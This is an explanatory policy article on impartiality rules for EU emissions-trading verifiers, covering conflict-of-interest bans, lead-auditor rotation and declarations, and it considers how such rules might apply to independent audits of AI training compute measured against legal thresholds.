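# Impartiality rules for emissions verifiers and their use in auditing AI training compute

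## What emissions verifiers and compute auditors check, and how they can lose independence

Under the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Allowances cost money, so a company that reports fewer tonnes pays less. The company that runs the site or the aircraft fleet, known in EU law as the operator, writes its own emissions report, and a second company, the verifier, checks it. Because the operator chooses and pays the verifier, lawmakers have set impartiality rules that limit what else the verifier may sell to the operator, how long one person may lead the work, and which financial and personal ties the verifier may have.

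A similar problem is emerging in AI. Several laws now attach duties to a model according to its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Developers calculate that number themselves. An outside check of it, called a compute audit, raises the same question of independence that emissions regulators faced. But very few companies train models this large, and few outsiders have the skills to audit them. Rules written for thousands of industrial sites may not work in such a small field.

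### The yearly cycle in the EU ETS

Before the monitoring period starts, the operator must get the competent authority (the national regulator for the scheme) to approve its monitoring plan. The plan sets out how the operator will measure and calculate its emissions. At a gas-fired plant, the calculation can be a single multiplication. For example, 1,000 terajoules of gas multiplied by about 56 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule gives about 56,000 tonnes of CO2. The plan specifies which meter is used for the amount of gas and where the figure for CO2 per terajoule comes from.

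The operator then monitors its emissions through the calendar year, drafts its report and has a verifier check it. According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, the verified report must reach the authority by 31 March of the following year, and the operator must surrender its allowances by 30 September. An operator that surrenders too few is publicly named and pays €100 for each missing tonne, a rate that rises with inflation. It must still surrender the missing allowances, so an operator 10,000 tonnes short would owe €1 million at the base rate as well as 10,000 allowances.

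Verifiers check more than the operator's arithmetic. In *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2026), the European Commission's guidance on aviation, verification means independently examining how the operator carried out its monitoring plan, where its data came from and how good the result is. The guidance is based on the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), known as the Accreditation and Verification Regulation (AVR), which requires "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that the report contains no material misstatement, meaning no error or omission large enough to matter. The verifier must work with professional scepticism and report any breach of the monitoring rules, even if the authority approved the monitoring plan.

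A lead auditor directs the work and is responsible for it. An independent reviewer, someone in the verifier's organisation who took no part in the audit, checks the file before the verifier issues its verification report. If the verifier cannot call the operator's emissions report satisfactory, the authority substitutes its own conservative estimate of the emissions, which gives the operator a good reason to want a clean opinion. A national accreditation body licenses the verifier and inspects it every year, and experts from other countries' accreditation bodies review that body.

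### What a compute audit would check

The simplest way to calculate training compute starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × training time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, 30,000 chips with that peak speed would perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). At 38%, they would perform about 9.85 × 10^25.

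Those two results fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold. Illinois, California and New York all define the models they regulate by a threshold of 10^26 operations, and New York's definition also requires that the compute cost more than $100 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The EU's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Legislators chose compute partly because it is a useful proxy for what a model can do. The research group Epoch AI finds that training compute is related to benchmark scores.

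No law yet requires an outside audit of the compute figure. Illinois comes closest, with a yearly independent audit from 2028, but according to Levi and colleagues, the auditor examines whether a large developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work. The operations count determines whether the Act applies. A developer that put its largest model at 9.85 × 10^25 operations would have no frontier model under the Act, so no auditor would be there to question the 38%.

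Compute audits remain largely a proposal, so this account of how an auditor would check that figure is an inference, mostly from the formula. Purchase records and cloud invoices show the most chips a developer could have used, but the auditor needs the logs that assign machines to jobs to learn how many were used for this particular model. The manufacturer's data sheet gives peak speed, which depends on the number format; many chips run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic. Training time depends on whether failed runs, restarts and later fine-tuning are counted. Utilisation is the least reliable of the four inputs, since it comes from the developer's own performance logs. The auditor can cross-check the total against the model's size and training data, because common model designs take roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training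 data. If the two estimates differ by a factor of three, the gap needs explaining.

These checks depend on the auditor's access to company information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors of leading AI companies see non-public information, including compute allocation, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. Their proposal concerns safety and security claims in general and grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information the company provides. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible. A low-level audit of compute could confirm that the developer multiplied correctly and that its logs agree with one another, but it would be much weaker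 evidence that the logs were complete.

It is easy to see why people want an outside check. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the co-chairs observe that frontier labs are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always support what developers report. They were writing about AI evaluation, not compute, but a developer's statement about its compute is no easier for an outsider to confirm.

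In the emissions market, every tonne left out of a report saves the operator the price of an allowance, so the temptation to under-report is spread fairly evenly across operators and sizes of error. When a law applies only above a compute threshold, a developer at 5 × 10^26 gains nothing by under-reporting by a few per cent, but one at 1.04 × 10^26 can fall below the threshold and escape the law. A compute auditor could therefore go years before its judgement on utilisation decided whether the law applied to a developer.

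### Four ways to lose impartiality

Verifiers in the EU ETS work to an international standard, ISO 14065. *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2012), a European Commission note, paraphrases the standard's principle of impartiality as requiring the verifier to decide on objective evidence from the verification, without influence from other interests or parties. Whether the verifier appears impartial also matters. FINAS (2022), Finland's accreditation body, distinguishes subjective impartiality, where a body believes itself to be impartial, from objective impartiality, where outsiders have no justified suspicion that it is not. Objective impartiality is harder to achieve and, for a compute audit, probably more important, since hardly anyone outside could repeat the work.

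Under the AVR, the European Commission requires verifiers to be independent of the operator, the authorities that run the scheme and the bodies that trade allowances.

In its guidance for ETS2, a newer system for fuel used in buildings and road transport, the European Commission lists the same five risks to impartiality that it recognises for industrial sites: source of revenue, self-interest, self-review, familiarity and intimidation. Source of revenue and self-interest are similar enough to treat as one, which leaves four. The compute examples below are hypothetical.

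**Self-interest** means that the auditor gains or loses by the result. The clearest example in the Commission's guidance is a team member who owns shares in the company being verified. An engineer who owns stock in an AI developer and is assigned to check whether its new model crossed 10^26 would be in the same position. Fees are a less obvious source of self-interest. Italy's accreditation body, Accredia (2020), considers it a potential threat to impartiality in itself that certifiers are paid by their clients, and notes that a certifier with few clients depends on keeping all of them. Accredia still accepts a certifier with only one client if the certifier manages the danger in its own risk analysis, but it then increases its surveillance and examines the certifier's balance sheet.

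**Self-review** occurs when people check work that they designed, wrote or advised on. The European Commission gives the example of a lead auditor who used to work for the consultancy that installed the client's fuel or emissions monitoring system. If the system undercounts, the auditor will either miss the fault or have to expose a former employer's mistake. In compute auditing, a firm might build the software that records a developer's chip-hours, or advise the developer that failed runs need not count, and then audit the total a year later. Even honest auditors may miss errors in their own work, because people tend to find their own reasoning convincing when they review it.

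**Familiarity** is the gradual loss of scepticism after long or close dealings with a client. A lead auditor in their fourth year at the same cement works, who knows the site manager and remembers that last year's odd meter reading had an innocent explanation, might accept this year's without asking. Familiarity can also come from a previous job, and the Commission lists having a team member who worked for the client within the past year as a possible unacceptable risk. Previous employment seems the more likely source in AI, because the people who best understand utilisation logs learned to read them inside the companies that train large models. A competent compute auditor may well be checking the work of former colleagues.

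**Pressure from the client**, which the Commission calls intimidation, can arise without explicit threats. Suppose a verifier finds gaps in the data in mid-March, two weeks before the deadline, and the operator refuses to pay for the extra days needed to follow them up. The AVR guards against this by requiring the contract to let the verifier charge for additional time when it discovers errors or missing data. Without that clause, the verifier would have to cover the extra work itself. An AI developer can exert more pressure because it controls access to the evidence. Brundage and colleagues report that when developers let outside assessors see non-public information, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An auditor who doubts a utilisation figure may therefore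 have to request more logs from the company that decides whether to hire it again.

### The trouble with a tiny pool

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to replace the auditor. Rules against self-review exclude firms that advised the client, and rules against familiarity require a new lead auditor, or a new firm, after some years. An auditor who owns shares in the client must leave the team. These remedies all depend on finding another auditor who is equally competent and doesn't have the same conflict.

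This assumption is mostly safe for emissions, partly because of EU law. The European Commission points out that verifiers may work across national borders and that governments may not impose discriminatory requirements on foreign verifiers, so an operator in a small country can hire from abroad. Even so, the Commission's guidance still makes special allowance for verifiers that employ only two lead auditors. Compute auditors may not be as free to work across borders, because training logs and data-centre records are sensitive and a government might well object to a foreign firm reading them. That would split an already small pool of auditors along national lines.

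The number of developers is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) covers the computing capacity of five of the world's top frontier developers, including OpenAI. Epoch selected leading companies and did not count every developer above the legal threshold of 10^26 operations, so five is a rough guide to the size of the field and the number above the threshold may be higher. There are also few organisations that could audit them.

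Independence is harder to protect when there are few auditors or few clients. If conflicts of interest rule out three audit firms, a client can still choose among 37 in a field of forty, but only one remains in a field of four, and the regulator has to accept that firm whatever its faults. A firm that audited all five of Epoch's developers for equal fees would lose a fifth of its audit income if any one of them left. Most firms would have fewer clients than that, and some would be close to the single-client certifier that worries Accredia.

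Adding people to an audit, instead of removing them, only partly avoids this problem. The independent reviewer can come from the same firm, but under the AVR must meet the same competence requirements as a lead auditor. Each engagement therefore needs two highly qualified people, and neither can do the other's job on it.

The EU ETS requires no auditor in one case. If an airline emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year and Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation, generates its report from flight data with no input from the airline, the European Commission treats the emissions as already verified. The airline would profit from changing the figures, but it never handles them. A cloud provider's usage records might serve a similar purpose for a developer that rents its chips, if the provider has no stake in the developer. A developer that trains in its own data centres has no outside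 organisation to generate such records.

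## EU rules against advising the operator, and conflict-of-interest declarations

A firm that builds a developer's compute-logging software and later audits the logs is reviewing its own work. EU law already prohibits the equivalent at a power station. Under Article 43 of the AVR, a firm that helps an operator measure and report its emissions may not also verify them.

The article's first six paragraphs cover ownership, advice, related companies, outsourcing and internal controls, and later paragraphs limit how long one lead auditor may verify the same site. The European Commission's consolidated text gives the law as of 1 January 2025. One amendment has followed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025), in force since 22 June 2025, lengthened the list of forbidden services and is the latest change to the AVR on the Commission's list of current rules.

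### Ownership and allowance trading

A verifier may not be an operator, own one or be owned by one, and this applies to every part of the verifier's legal entity. The AVR's wording is "an operator", which isn't limited to the one being verified. Read literally, this would bar a certification company that ran its own gas-fired plant in the EU ETS from verifying any operator. The AVR sets no minimum stake, so it is unclear whether holding one per cent of a listed utility makes a verifier its owner. A broader clause also bars the verifier from having any relations with its client that could affect its independence.

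The verifier must also be independent of bodies that trade emission allowances. Article 43 gives no reason for this, but a plausible one is that verifiers see emissions figures before the market does. If a large utility has emitted far more than expected, it will need more allowances, and a trader who heard about it in early March could buy before the price rose. An AI auditor with an investment arm would be in a similar position, since a developer's training schedule would interest anyone who trades its shares.

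### Help that a verifier may not give

Under Article 43(3), the verifier must turn down any operator that poses an unacceptable risk to its impartiality or creates a conflict of interest. It also must not assign employees or contractors with an actual or potential conflict to the verification. The article also lists specific services that always count as a conflict.

Under EU rules, one service a verifier may not provide to an operator is consulting on the monitoring and reporting process set out in the monitoring plan. This includes developing the calculation method and drafting the plan or the emissions report. For example, if a firm worked out which meter a gas-fired plant should rely on and wrote that into the plan, it could not then verify the plant's emissions.

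The other is technical assistance in developing or maintaining the system that monitors and reports emissions. Because the rule covers maintenance, it applies even to a firm that only keeps the operator's emissions database running. Such a firm may know exactly where the database goes wrong, but it also has a reason not to disclose it.

A verifier can't resolve either conflict by disclosing it or by sending different people. The ban covers the whole legal entity, so if a company's Lisbon office drafted the monitoring plan, its Warsaw office cannot verify the result. This rule is stricter than a system that lets firms manage conflicts case by case, and simpler than California's, which grades conflicts by severity.

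The 2025 amendment added two cases, both about climate-neutrality plans. Some operators need such a plan, with targets and investments, to receive their full free allocation of allowances, and a verifier later checks their report on whether they have met the targets. A firm may not verify the report if it helped to write the report or the plan, or if it advised on the plan's investments, including by estimating how much they would cut emissions. The amendment also extended the ban on technical assistance to systems that track the non-CO2 effects of flying.

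The two new cases apply only when the firm verifies the climate-neutrality report. Suppose a firm advises a steelworks on a new furnace that appears in the steelworks' plan. The new wording stops the firm from verifying whether the steelworks met its climate targets, but not from verifying its ordinary annual emissions. Anyone who objected to the firm verifying those emissions would have to rely on the general rule about unacceptable risk. The EU ban depends on what the firm worked on and what it is now checking, so a compute law that copied it would have to list the relevant documents and systems carefully.

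### Recommendations that a verifier must give

However, Article 30 of the AVR requires a verifier to include recommendations in its verification report if it sees room for improvement in the operator's risk assessment, data handling, written procedures or monitoring. The next year's verifier, which may be the same firm, must check whether the operator followed the recommendations.

Recommending can be hard to distinguish from consulting. A verifier may tell an operator that somebody should check the gas meter readings before they enter the database, and that nobody does so now. If it then writes the checking procedure, it has developed part of the system it will verify. A useful test is who chooses the solution. The verifier may identify the problem, but the operator (or a separate consultant) has to decide how to fix it. Even so, a verifier that returns a year later to check a fix it suggested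 is to some extent judging its own idea. The AVR allows this small amount of self-review, presumably because verification would be less useful if verifiers couldn't share what they learned.

### Related companies and referral fees

If the ban covered only the legal entity, a firm could avoid it by moving its consultants into a subsidiary. Article 43(4) addresses this in two ways.

A conflict of interest exists where the relationship between the verifier and the operator is based on shared ownership, governance, management, staff, resources or finances, or on joint contracts or marketing. The verifier's impartiality also counts as compromised if the operator bought the forbidden help from a consultancy that has any of these ties to the verifier. In the consultancy's case, the ties also include sales commissions and other rewards for referring clients.

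So a consultancy and a verifier that have different owners and share no staff can still fall under the rule. If the consultancy writes monitoring plans and receives €2,000 for each client it sends to the verifier, both firms have an interest in keeping the client happy. The verifier also has a reason not to embarrass the consultancy by finding faults in its plans.

The list of ties ends in "and", which could suggest that a conflict requires all of them at once. The rule would then cover almost no cases, so any one tie should probably be enough. The 2025 amendment left a more serious gap because it did not add the new kinds of forbidden help to Article 43(4), which refers only to the two older ones. As a result, no specific rule stops a verifier's sister company from advising on a climate-neutrality plan that the verifier will later check, although the verifier itself may not do so. An accreditation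 body would again have to rely on the general rule.

### What the ban leaves open

Article 43 does not specifically ban unrelated services. A verifier can sell the operator workplace-safety training or certify its quality management, and the article does not limit its earnings from such work. An accreditation body could still object to a very large contract, because the article lists the forbidden services as examples of a wider rule. But it would have to argue that the contract breaks that rule, whereas a firm that drafted the monitoring plan is disqualified automatically.

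The article also sets no waiting period between advising an operator and verifying its emissions. It forbids verification where the verifier "provides" consulting or technical help, in the present tense. For related consultancies, the test is whether the operator "has received" such help, which seems to cover past work too. Taken literally, the law would treat a sister company's old advice more strictly than the verifier's own. The first six paragraphs don't require a gap in the other direction either, so a firm could verify a plant this year and start advising it the next, as long as it gave up the verification.

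The Commission's guidance narrows the gap a little by treating a team member who worked for the client within the past year as a possible unacceptable risk. But the Commission notes in *Akrediteerimis- ja tõendamismäärus* (2025), the Estonian version of its current explanatory guidance, that the explanations are not legally binding, so a verifier that disagrees with an example can argue from the article itself.

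### What the ISO standards add

The AVR obliges verifiers to follow ISO 14065, which sets out how a firm should organise itself to stay impartial. The European Commission's 2012 note on an earlier edition of the standard lists the requirements. Top management must commit to impartiality and publicly state how the firm manages conflicts of interest. Employment contracts or formal rules must oblige staff to act impartially, and internal procedures should make them report any possible conflict to management. The firm must also review its finances and sources of income for threats to its impartiality. This last requirement comes closest to addressing a verifier's dependence on one large client, although the Commission mentions no percentage.

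Someone must also oversee the verifier's impartiality. The Commission suggests an independent committee, non-executive directors or internal auditors. A one-person verifier can hire an outsider to do this, and the same outsider may also carry out the independent review if holding both roles doesn't compromise the review. Very small firms must still meet the same impartiality requirements as larger ones.

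A verifier that shows it complies with ISO 14065 is presumed to meet the AVR requirements that the standard also covers. If the accreditation body disagrees, it has to prove that the verifier does not comply.

More recent editions of ISO 14065 build on ISO/IEC 17029, a general standard for organisations that verify claims of any kind. European Accreditation, the umbrella body for Europe's national accreditors, planned for that change in *EA-6/03* (2018), the document accreditors must use when they assess emissions verifiers. ISO/IEC 17029 may be more useful for compute than ISO 14065, since nothing in it depends on greenhouse gases. It could supply the rules on committees, contracts and records, so a compute law would only need to define the forbidden services.

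### Declarations, records and outsourcing

The AVR requires individuals whom a verifier hires on contract to sign a declaration agreeing to follow the firm's procedures and confirming that they have no conflict of interest in the work. ISO 14065 also requires them to commit to raising any concerns about impartiality. For its own employees, the verifier relies on employment terms and the duty to report conflicts to management.

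A declaration can go out of date, for example if an auditor who signs in September inherits shares in the operator in January or starts talking to it about a job. The AVR therefore requires the verifier to have a continuous process for monitoring risks to impartiality and acting on them. The process must cover the verifier, the rest of its legal entity, related organisations and everyone involved in the verification. The verifier must also keep records on the impartiality of its personnel, which according to the Commission's 2012 note include each person's relations with other organisations.

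The verifier must itself conclude the contract with the operator, carry out the independent review and issue the verification report. It may outsource other work to another company if the operator agrees, the other company can show independent evidence that it meets the AVR's requirements, and the verifier keeps full responsibility. Hiring an individual does not count as outsourcing if the verifier takes full responsibility for that person's work, so a one-person firm can bring in an independent reviewer. The reviewer can be a freelancer who signed a no-conflict agreement for that job, but not another audit firm.

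Most of the people who see these declarations work for the verifier. The national accreditation body can also examine them, because the AVR requires the verifier to keep these records to demonstrate compliance. The operator gets information about the members of the audit team, but it is the party least likely to complain about an auditor who favours it. The competent authority can prompt scrutiny indirectly. The European Commission explains that if an authority finds significant errors that the verifier should have caught, it must tell the accreditation body, which can then look into the verifier's work.

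Articles 42 and 43, which govern records and impartiality, do not require the verifier to publish individual declarations. The public can read the firm's general statement and ask about its activities and the kinds of site it is accredited to verify. For example, the *Impartiality, Independence and Integrity Statement* of Normec Verifavia, a French verifier, commits the firm to identifying and managing risks that arise from particular projects, relationships or circumstances. A statement like this shows that a system exists, but readers would need the records behind it to find out whether a certain auditor used to work for a certain airline. A request under laws on access to environmental information might reach documents that an authority or accreditation body holds, but it is doubtful that a list of an auditor's shareholdings counts as environmental information.

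This secrecy weakens what FINAS calls objective impartiality, because outsiders can't see the declarations and have to trust that the accreditation body read them properly. That may be good enough for a scheme with several thousand industrial sites and yearly inspections of verifiers. A compute audit scheme would have so few auditors that a regulator could summarize each audit firm's ties to each developer on a single page, and publishing that summary would probably be worthwhile.

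If a conflict is discovered after the verifier has issued its report, ISO 14065 requires the verifier to consult the operator and decide whether to revise its opinion. The competent authority can still replace the reported emissions with its own conservative estimate, so an undeclared conflict can also cost the operator money.

### A firm that built the compute log

Suppose a firm builds the system that an AI developer uses to record chip-hours. The developer uses it for the training run in the previous section's example, which ran for 100 days on 30,000 chips and took about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. But the system saves a job's chip-hours only when the job closes normally. When hardware fails, engineers restart training from the last saved copy of the model, and the system loses the hours before the crash, even though most of that work went into the finished model. The lost hours add up to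 six days, so the log shows 94 days and about 9.75 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold.

The developer then asks the same firm to audit the total. Nobody has lied, but the firm's auditors would probably treat the list of closed jobs as complete, because their own colleagues designed the system on that assumption. They could compare the reported figure with the log, find that they match and approve the figure.

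The AVR does not apply to compute. If a legislator copied its rules, they would give the following answers for different links between the audit firm and the logging system:

| The audit firm's link | Nearest AVR rule | May it audit? |
|---|---|---|
| It built or maintains the system | Technical assistance, Article 43(3) | No |
| It wrote the developer's method for counting failed runs | Consulting, Article 43(3) | No |
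| Its sister company built the system | Related consultancy, Article 43(4) | No |
| The builder pays it for referring clients | Referral commissions, Article 43(4) | No |
| It has since hired an engineer who worked on the system | Staff conflicts, Article 43(3) | Yes, without that engineer |
| It built the system three years ago and then left | General rule, Article 43(3) | Unclear |
| It built the developer's payroll software | General rule, Article 43(3) | Probably |

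The unclear case is the most worrying because the faulty code is still running, so the firm would be checking its own work, however long ago it left. A fixed waiting period would not solve this, since the fault can easily outlast it. A compute law could instead disqualify the firm that built the system for as long as the developer uses it or relies on its records. California's AB 1405, on AI auditors, also bans self-review, as a later section explains.

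### When the auditors are also the builders

Few people outside the AI developers understand training logs well enough to audit them, and many of those few have built such systems themselves. A strict ban might exclude the engineers who would notice six missing days in a log and leave the work to accountants who would overlook the gap, in which case the audit would be no more useful than one by a conflicted auditor.

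The ban would exclude fewer people than this suggests, because it applies only to particular clients. An engineer who built one developer's logging system could still audit another developer's. The number of auditors excluded depends on who sells the systems. If five developers bought from five different firms, each would lose one candidate auditor, but if all five bought from the same firm, the best-informed specialists could audit none of them. Large developers may well build their own systems, in which case the ban would exclude hardly any outside firms, and auditors' past employment would be the bigger problem. Builders who audit each other's clients would also have a reason to go easy on each other, and Article 43 does not mention such swaps.

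It also takes less skill to test a logging system than to build one. An auditor could run a job on 1,000 chips for an hour, kill it and look for 1,000 chip-hours in the log. If they are missing, the auditor has found a fault without reading any code. The hard part is thinking of the test, and someone who has never watched a training run crash might not think of it.

The AVR lets a team combine different skills to cover such gaps. At least one member must understand the technical side of the operator's monitoring, and the lead auditor can bring in a technical expert to work under their direction. The builder could not be that expert, because the rule on staff conflicts covers contractors too. But the auditors could still question the builder as the developer's supplier and then test the answers. This would give them most of the builder's knowledge without letting the builder judge its own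 work.

The EU faced a mild version of this problem in 2025, when it added the non-CO2 effects of aviation to the AVR. Checking those effects takes different expertise from checking fuel use. The European Commission's amendment created a separate accreditation for the work but let existing aviation verifiers check the simpler reports. As with small airlines' CO2 reports, a report generated entirely by the Commission's own tracking system or a tool it has approved counts as verified automatically. The Commission cited lower administrative burden, not a shortage of experts. Still, it relaxed the competence requirements for easy cases while applying the impartiality rules to the new subject in full.

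The EU's carbon border scheme, which charges importers for the emissions behind goods such as steel, could also draw on existing verifiers. The *Guidance on CBAM verification and accreditation for verifiers and national accreditation bodies* includes an accreditation process for verifiers already working in the EU ETS. Compute auditing has no comparable existing profession. The AVR requires a competent evaluator to observe auditors at work, and the verifier to train those who fall short. In a new field, the first evaluators and trainers would probably have to come from the firms that build the systems. They could teach without auditing their own clients, which would comply with the ban, but their students might still pick up some of their assumptions, including the one about closed jobs.

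## EU limits on how long one lead auditor may verify the same site

The later paragraphs of Article 43 address the risk of an auditor becoming too familiar with a site. A lead auditor who has verified the same factory for five years in a row may not verify it for the next three. The limit applies only to the individual auditor, so a verification firm can keep a client indefinitely if it changes lead auditors.

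### How the limit developed

The EU's 2012 regulation on verification did not limit how long one lead auditor could verify the same site. Its article on impartiality was otherwise much like today's.

When the European Commission replaced that regulation with the AVR in 2018, it added a limit for aviation only. A lead auditor who has carried out six annual verifications for an aircraft operator must then stop providing verification services to it for three consecutive years. The six include "any greenhouse gas verifications" the auditor starts for that operator after the AVR came into force, which seems to cover work outside the EU ETS as well.

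The limit for power stations and factories, which EU law calls installations, came two years later. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/2084* (2020) added the limit of five consecutive years and the three-year break, which apply from 1 January 2021. The limit covers verification of a site's emissions and of the data that determine its free allowances. The regulation's recitals explain other changes, such as virtual site visits, but not this limit or why it is five years for factories and six for airlines. The Commission gave a reason for rotation in its later guidance on ETS2, which is that verifying the same client for years can create risks of familiarity, self-review and intimidation.

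The 2020 amendment also added paragraph 6a, which applies much sooner. From the second year with the same operator, a verifier must consider the risk to its impartiality and take measures to reduce it. The paragraph doesn't specify which measures, so a firm could presumably comply by changing the independent reviewer or one of the auditors. Unlike the limit on lead auditors, paragraph 6a covers the firm's own long relationship with a client.

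These rules are still in force. The 2025 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, changed only paragraph 3 of Article 43. *The Greenhouse Gas Emissions Trading Scheme Order 2020* sets the same five-year limit and three-year break for installations in the UK's separate emissions scheme.

The five-year count began with 2021 data, even for auditors who had already led verifications of the same site. European Accreditation's *Question about Rotation of EU ETS Lead Verifiers* (2025), a published answer to a national accreditation body, confirms this. Someone who had led the verification of a cement works since 2013 could therefore do so for 13 years before the first compulsory break. The first auditors to reach the limit did so with 2025 data, which they had to finish checking by 31 March 2026. Someone else must lead the verification of the 2026 to 2028 data, and the original auditors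 can return for the 2029 data.

For fuel suppliers under ETS2, the count starts with 2026 data. The Commission's guidance says that an auditor who checked the data for 2026 to 2030 may return for the 2029 data. This must be a slip, because a three-year break after the 2030 data means the auditor may return for the 2034 data.

### Who has to rotate

Article 43(8) restricts "the EU ETS lead auditor" and doesn't mention the auditor's employer. It has no equivalent of California's time limit for verification firms, which a later section describes. The wording also suggests that an auditor's years at a site still count after the auditor moves to another verifier, though the new employer would have to ask about them.

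The limit for factories applies to one installation at a time. If a company runs two cement works, its verifier could swap the two lead auditors after five years, and both would still deal with the same head office and perhaps the same emissions manager. For airlines, the limit applies to the whole operator, which rules out such a swap. A compute law would face the same choice, and a limit for each data centre or model would achieve little if one team at the developer kept all the logs.

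Ordinary members of the audit team have no fixed limit. An auditor could work at a site for five years, qualify as a lead auditor and then lead the work there for another five. The European Commission leaves the rotation of other staff to the verifier's own procedures.

The Commission's ETS2 guidance lets a verifier with only two lead auditors swap the one who leads the work with the one who reviews it, even if the reviewer has reviewed the same client's file for five years. The Commission calls this a "weaker approach" to familiarity and expects the firm to take further measures.

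The exchange of roles seems to conflict with the wording of the AVR. A lead auditor on a break must stop "providing verification services", and Article 43(5) seems to count the independent review as a verification activity. On a strict reading, the outgoing lead auditor couldn't become the reviewer, and a two-person firm would have to bring in a third person. The Commission wrote the guidance for fuel suppliers and it isn't binding, but accreditation bodies will probably accept the exchange for factories too, because the two limits are worded almost identically.

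### Four years on and one year off

European Accreditation was asked about a verifier that had found a way to keep its lead auditors at their sites for longer. The national accreditation body had asked the firm who would lead the work at each installation up to 2031. From 2026, the firm planned to use one lead auditor for four years, a colleague for one year, then the first auditor for another four, and so on, so nobody would reach five consecutive years.

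The accreditation body asked whether it had a legally defensible argument against the firm's plan, and suggested two. The first was that every work pattern should include the same share of absence as five years of work followed by three years off, which is 37.5%. After four years of work, that would mean a break of 2.4 years, but the firm was planning only one year. The second argument was that a three-year break should follow any period as lead auditor, however short.

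European Accreditation rejected both arguments in September 2025. The three-year break applies only after five consecutive years, and a break after a shorter period need only last one year. Firms can probably rely on this answer, even though European Accreditation is not a court, because its members are the bodies that inspect verifiers.

The plan gives one person a much larger share of the work than the three-year break would allow:

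| Pattern | Years led per cycle | Share of years | Length of each absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five on, three off | 5 of 8 | 62.5% | 3 years |
| Four on, one off | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 year |

Over 40 years, the main auditor would lead the work 32 times under the firm's plan of four years on and one off, and 25 times under a pattern of five years on and three off. A fifth consecutive year lengthens the absence from one year to three, so a firm that wants the same person to lead a site's verifications as often as possible should always stop at four.

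The colleague's single year has some value, because a second person looks at the site at least once every five years and may find an error that the first has stopped noticing. But the colleague has to learn the site for just one report, and reopening an old decision would mean criticising the person who is about to take over again. The main auditor might also stay involved as the independent reviewer during the year off, since no compulsory break has begun and no fixed rule prevents it.

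The accreditation body can still rely on paragraph 6a, which requires the firm to reduce the risks of a repeat engagement. The European Commission says in its ETS2 guidance that after a shorter period the verifier must set the length of the break to suit the risk, and that the accreditation body will assess the verifier's procedures. The accreditation body could ask why one year was enough at a site that the same two people had shared since 2021. But it would have to argue each case on its facts, which is harder than counting years to enforce the five-year limit.

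### The different wording for airlines

The same plan would probably fail at an airline. The European Commission applies the aviation limit to a lead auditor who "undertakes six annual verifications", without the word "consecutive". Taken literally, this means a year off doesn't restart the count. An auditor who led for four years, took one off and returned would complete the sixth verification in year seven, and would then have to leave for three years. That auditor would work six years out of ten, compared with six out of nine without the year off, so the firm would gain nothing from it.

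This reading isn't certain, because the next sentence of the AVR refers to a "six years maximum period", which could mean six years in a row, and because European Accreditation's answer concerned only installations.

Counting every verification also has a drawback, because an auditor who filled in for a sick colleague six times in twenty years would have to take the same break as one who had led the work for six consecutive years. A limit of five years in any eight would solve both problems. Occasional work would rarely reach it, and nobody could lead the work in more than 62.5% of years over the long run. This is close to what the accreditation body sought with its argument about proportions, but it would require a change in the law.

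### Why rotation is manageable in Europe

The EU ETS covered 8,704 installations, 393 aircraft operators and 3,313 shipping companies in 2024, according to the Council of the EU. Article 43 does not mention shipping companies. If every installation changed its lead auditor once in five years, about 1,740 would do so in an average year. The first round could be much larger because the count of years began in 2021 for every site.

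The number of verifiers is harder to state because each national accreditation body keeps its own list. The number of lead auditors at each firm matters more for rotation, and rotation hardly increases how many a firm needs. Two lead auditors with twenty sites each can swap sites and still have twenty each. Most firms already have a possible successor in the independent reviewer, who is equally qualified. But a one-person verifier must bring in a lead auditor from outside or give up the client for three years.

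Verifiers have less room to rotate lead auditors in specialised industries. Accreditation covers particular groups of activities, and a verifier must set separate competence criteria for each, so a lead auditor who checks power stations can't automatically take over a steelworks. Where complex sectors are short of lead auditors, the Commission recommends that verifiers train more of their ordinary auditors for the role.

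An operator whose verifier runs out of eligible lead auditors can also hire a verifier accredited in another member state. Article 67 of the AVR requires every member state to accept such verifiers if the other country's accreditation body has passed a peer evaluation. An evaluation still under way is enough if it has found no breach of the rules. A Portuguese factory can therefore hire a verifier accredited only in Poland. If a country decides that running its own accreditation service makes no economic sense, Article 56 requires it to use another country's.

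The choice is somewhat narrower because the team must include someone who can communicate in the language required for the work, and its auditors must know the relevant national legislation and guidance. A later section gives an example of rotation among compute auditors in a hypothetical market with only three audit firms.

### What a site loses when its lead auditor leaves

Rotation brings a fresh look at the site but loses some knowledge of it. In emissions verification, the European Commission accepts that a new lead auditor may know less about the client, will need time to understand its processes and risks, and could overlook errors as a result. A later section covers research on the same trade-off in financial auditing.

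A gas-fired plant might have a backup boiler with its own meter that runs only when the main unit is down for maintenance. A lead auditor in their fifth year at the site knows to ask whether the boiler ran this winter, while a new one sees a plausible total for the main meter and may not realise that the boiler's reading is missing.

The Commission's remedy is for the verifier to keep a good internal file. The file should record the verifier's analysis of the main risks, the problems it found, the reasons for its decisions, how the client's accounting works and how good the client's data are. A new lead auditor will then know to ask about things the previous one recorded, such as a particular boiler.

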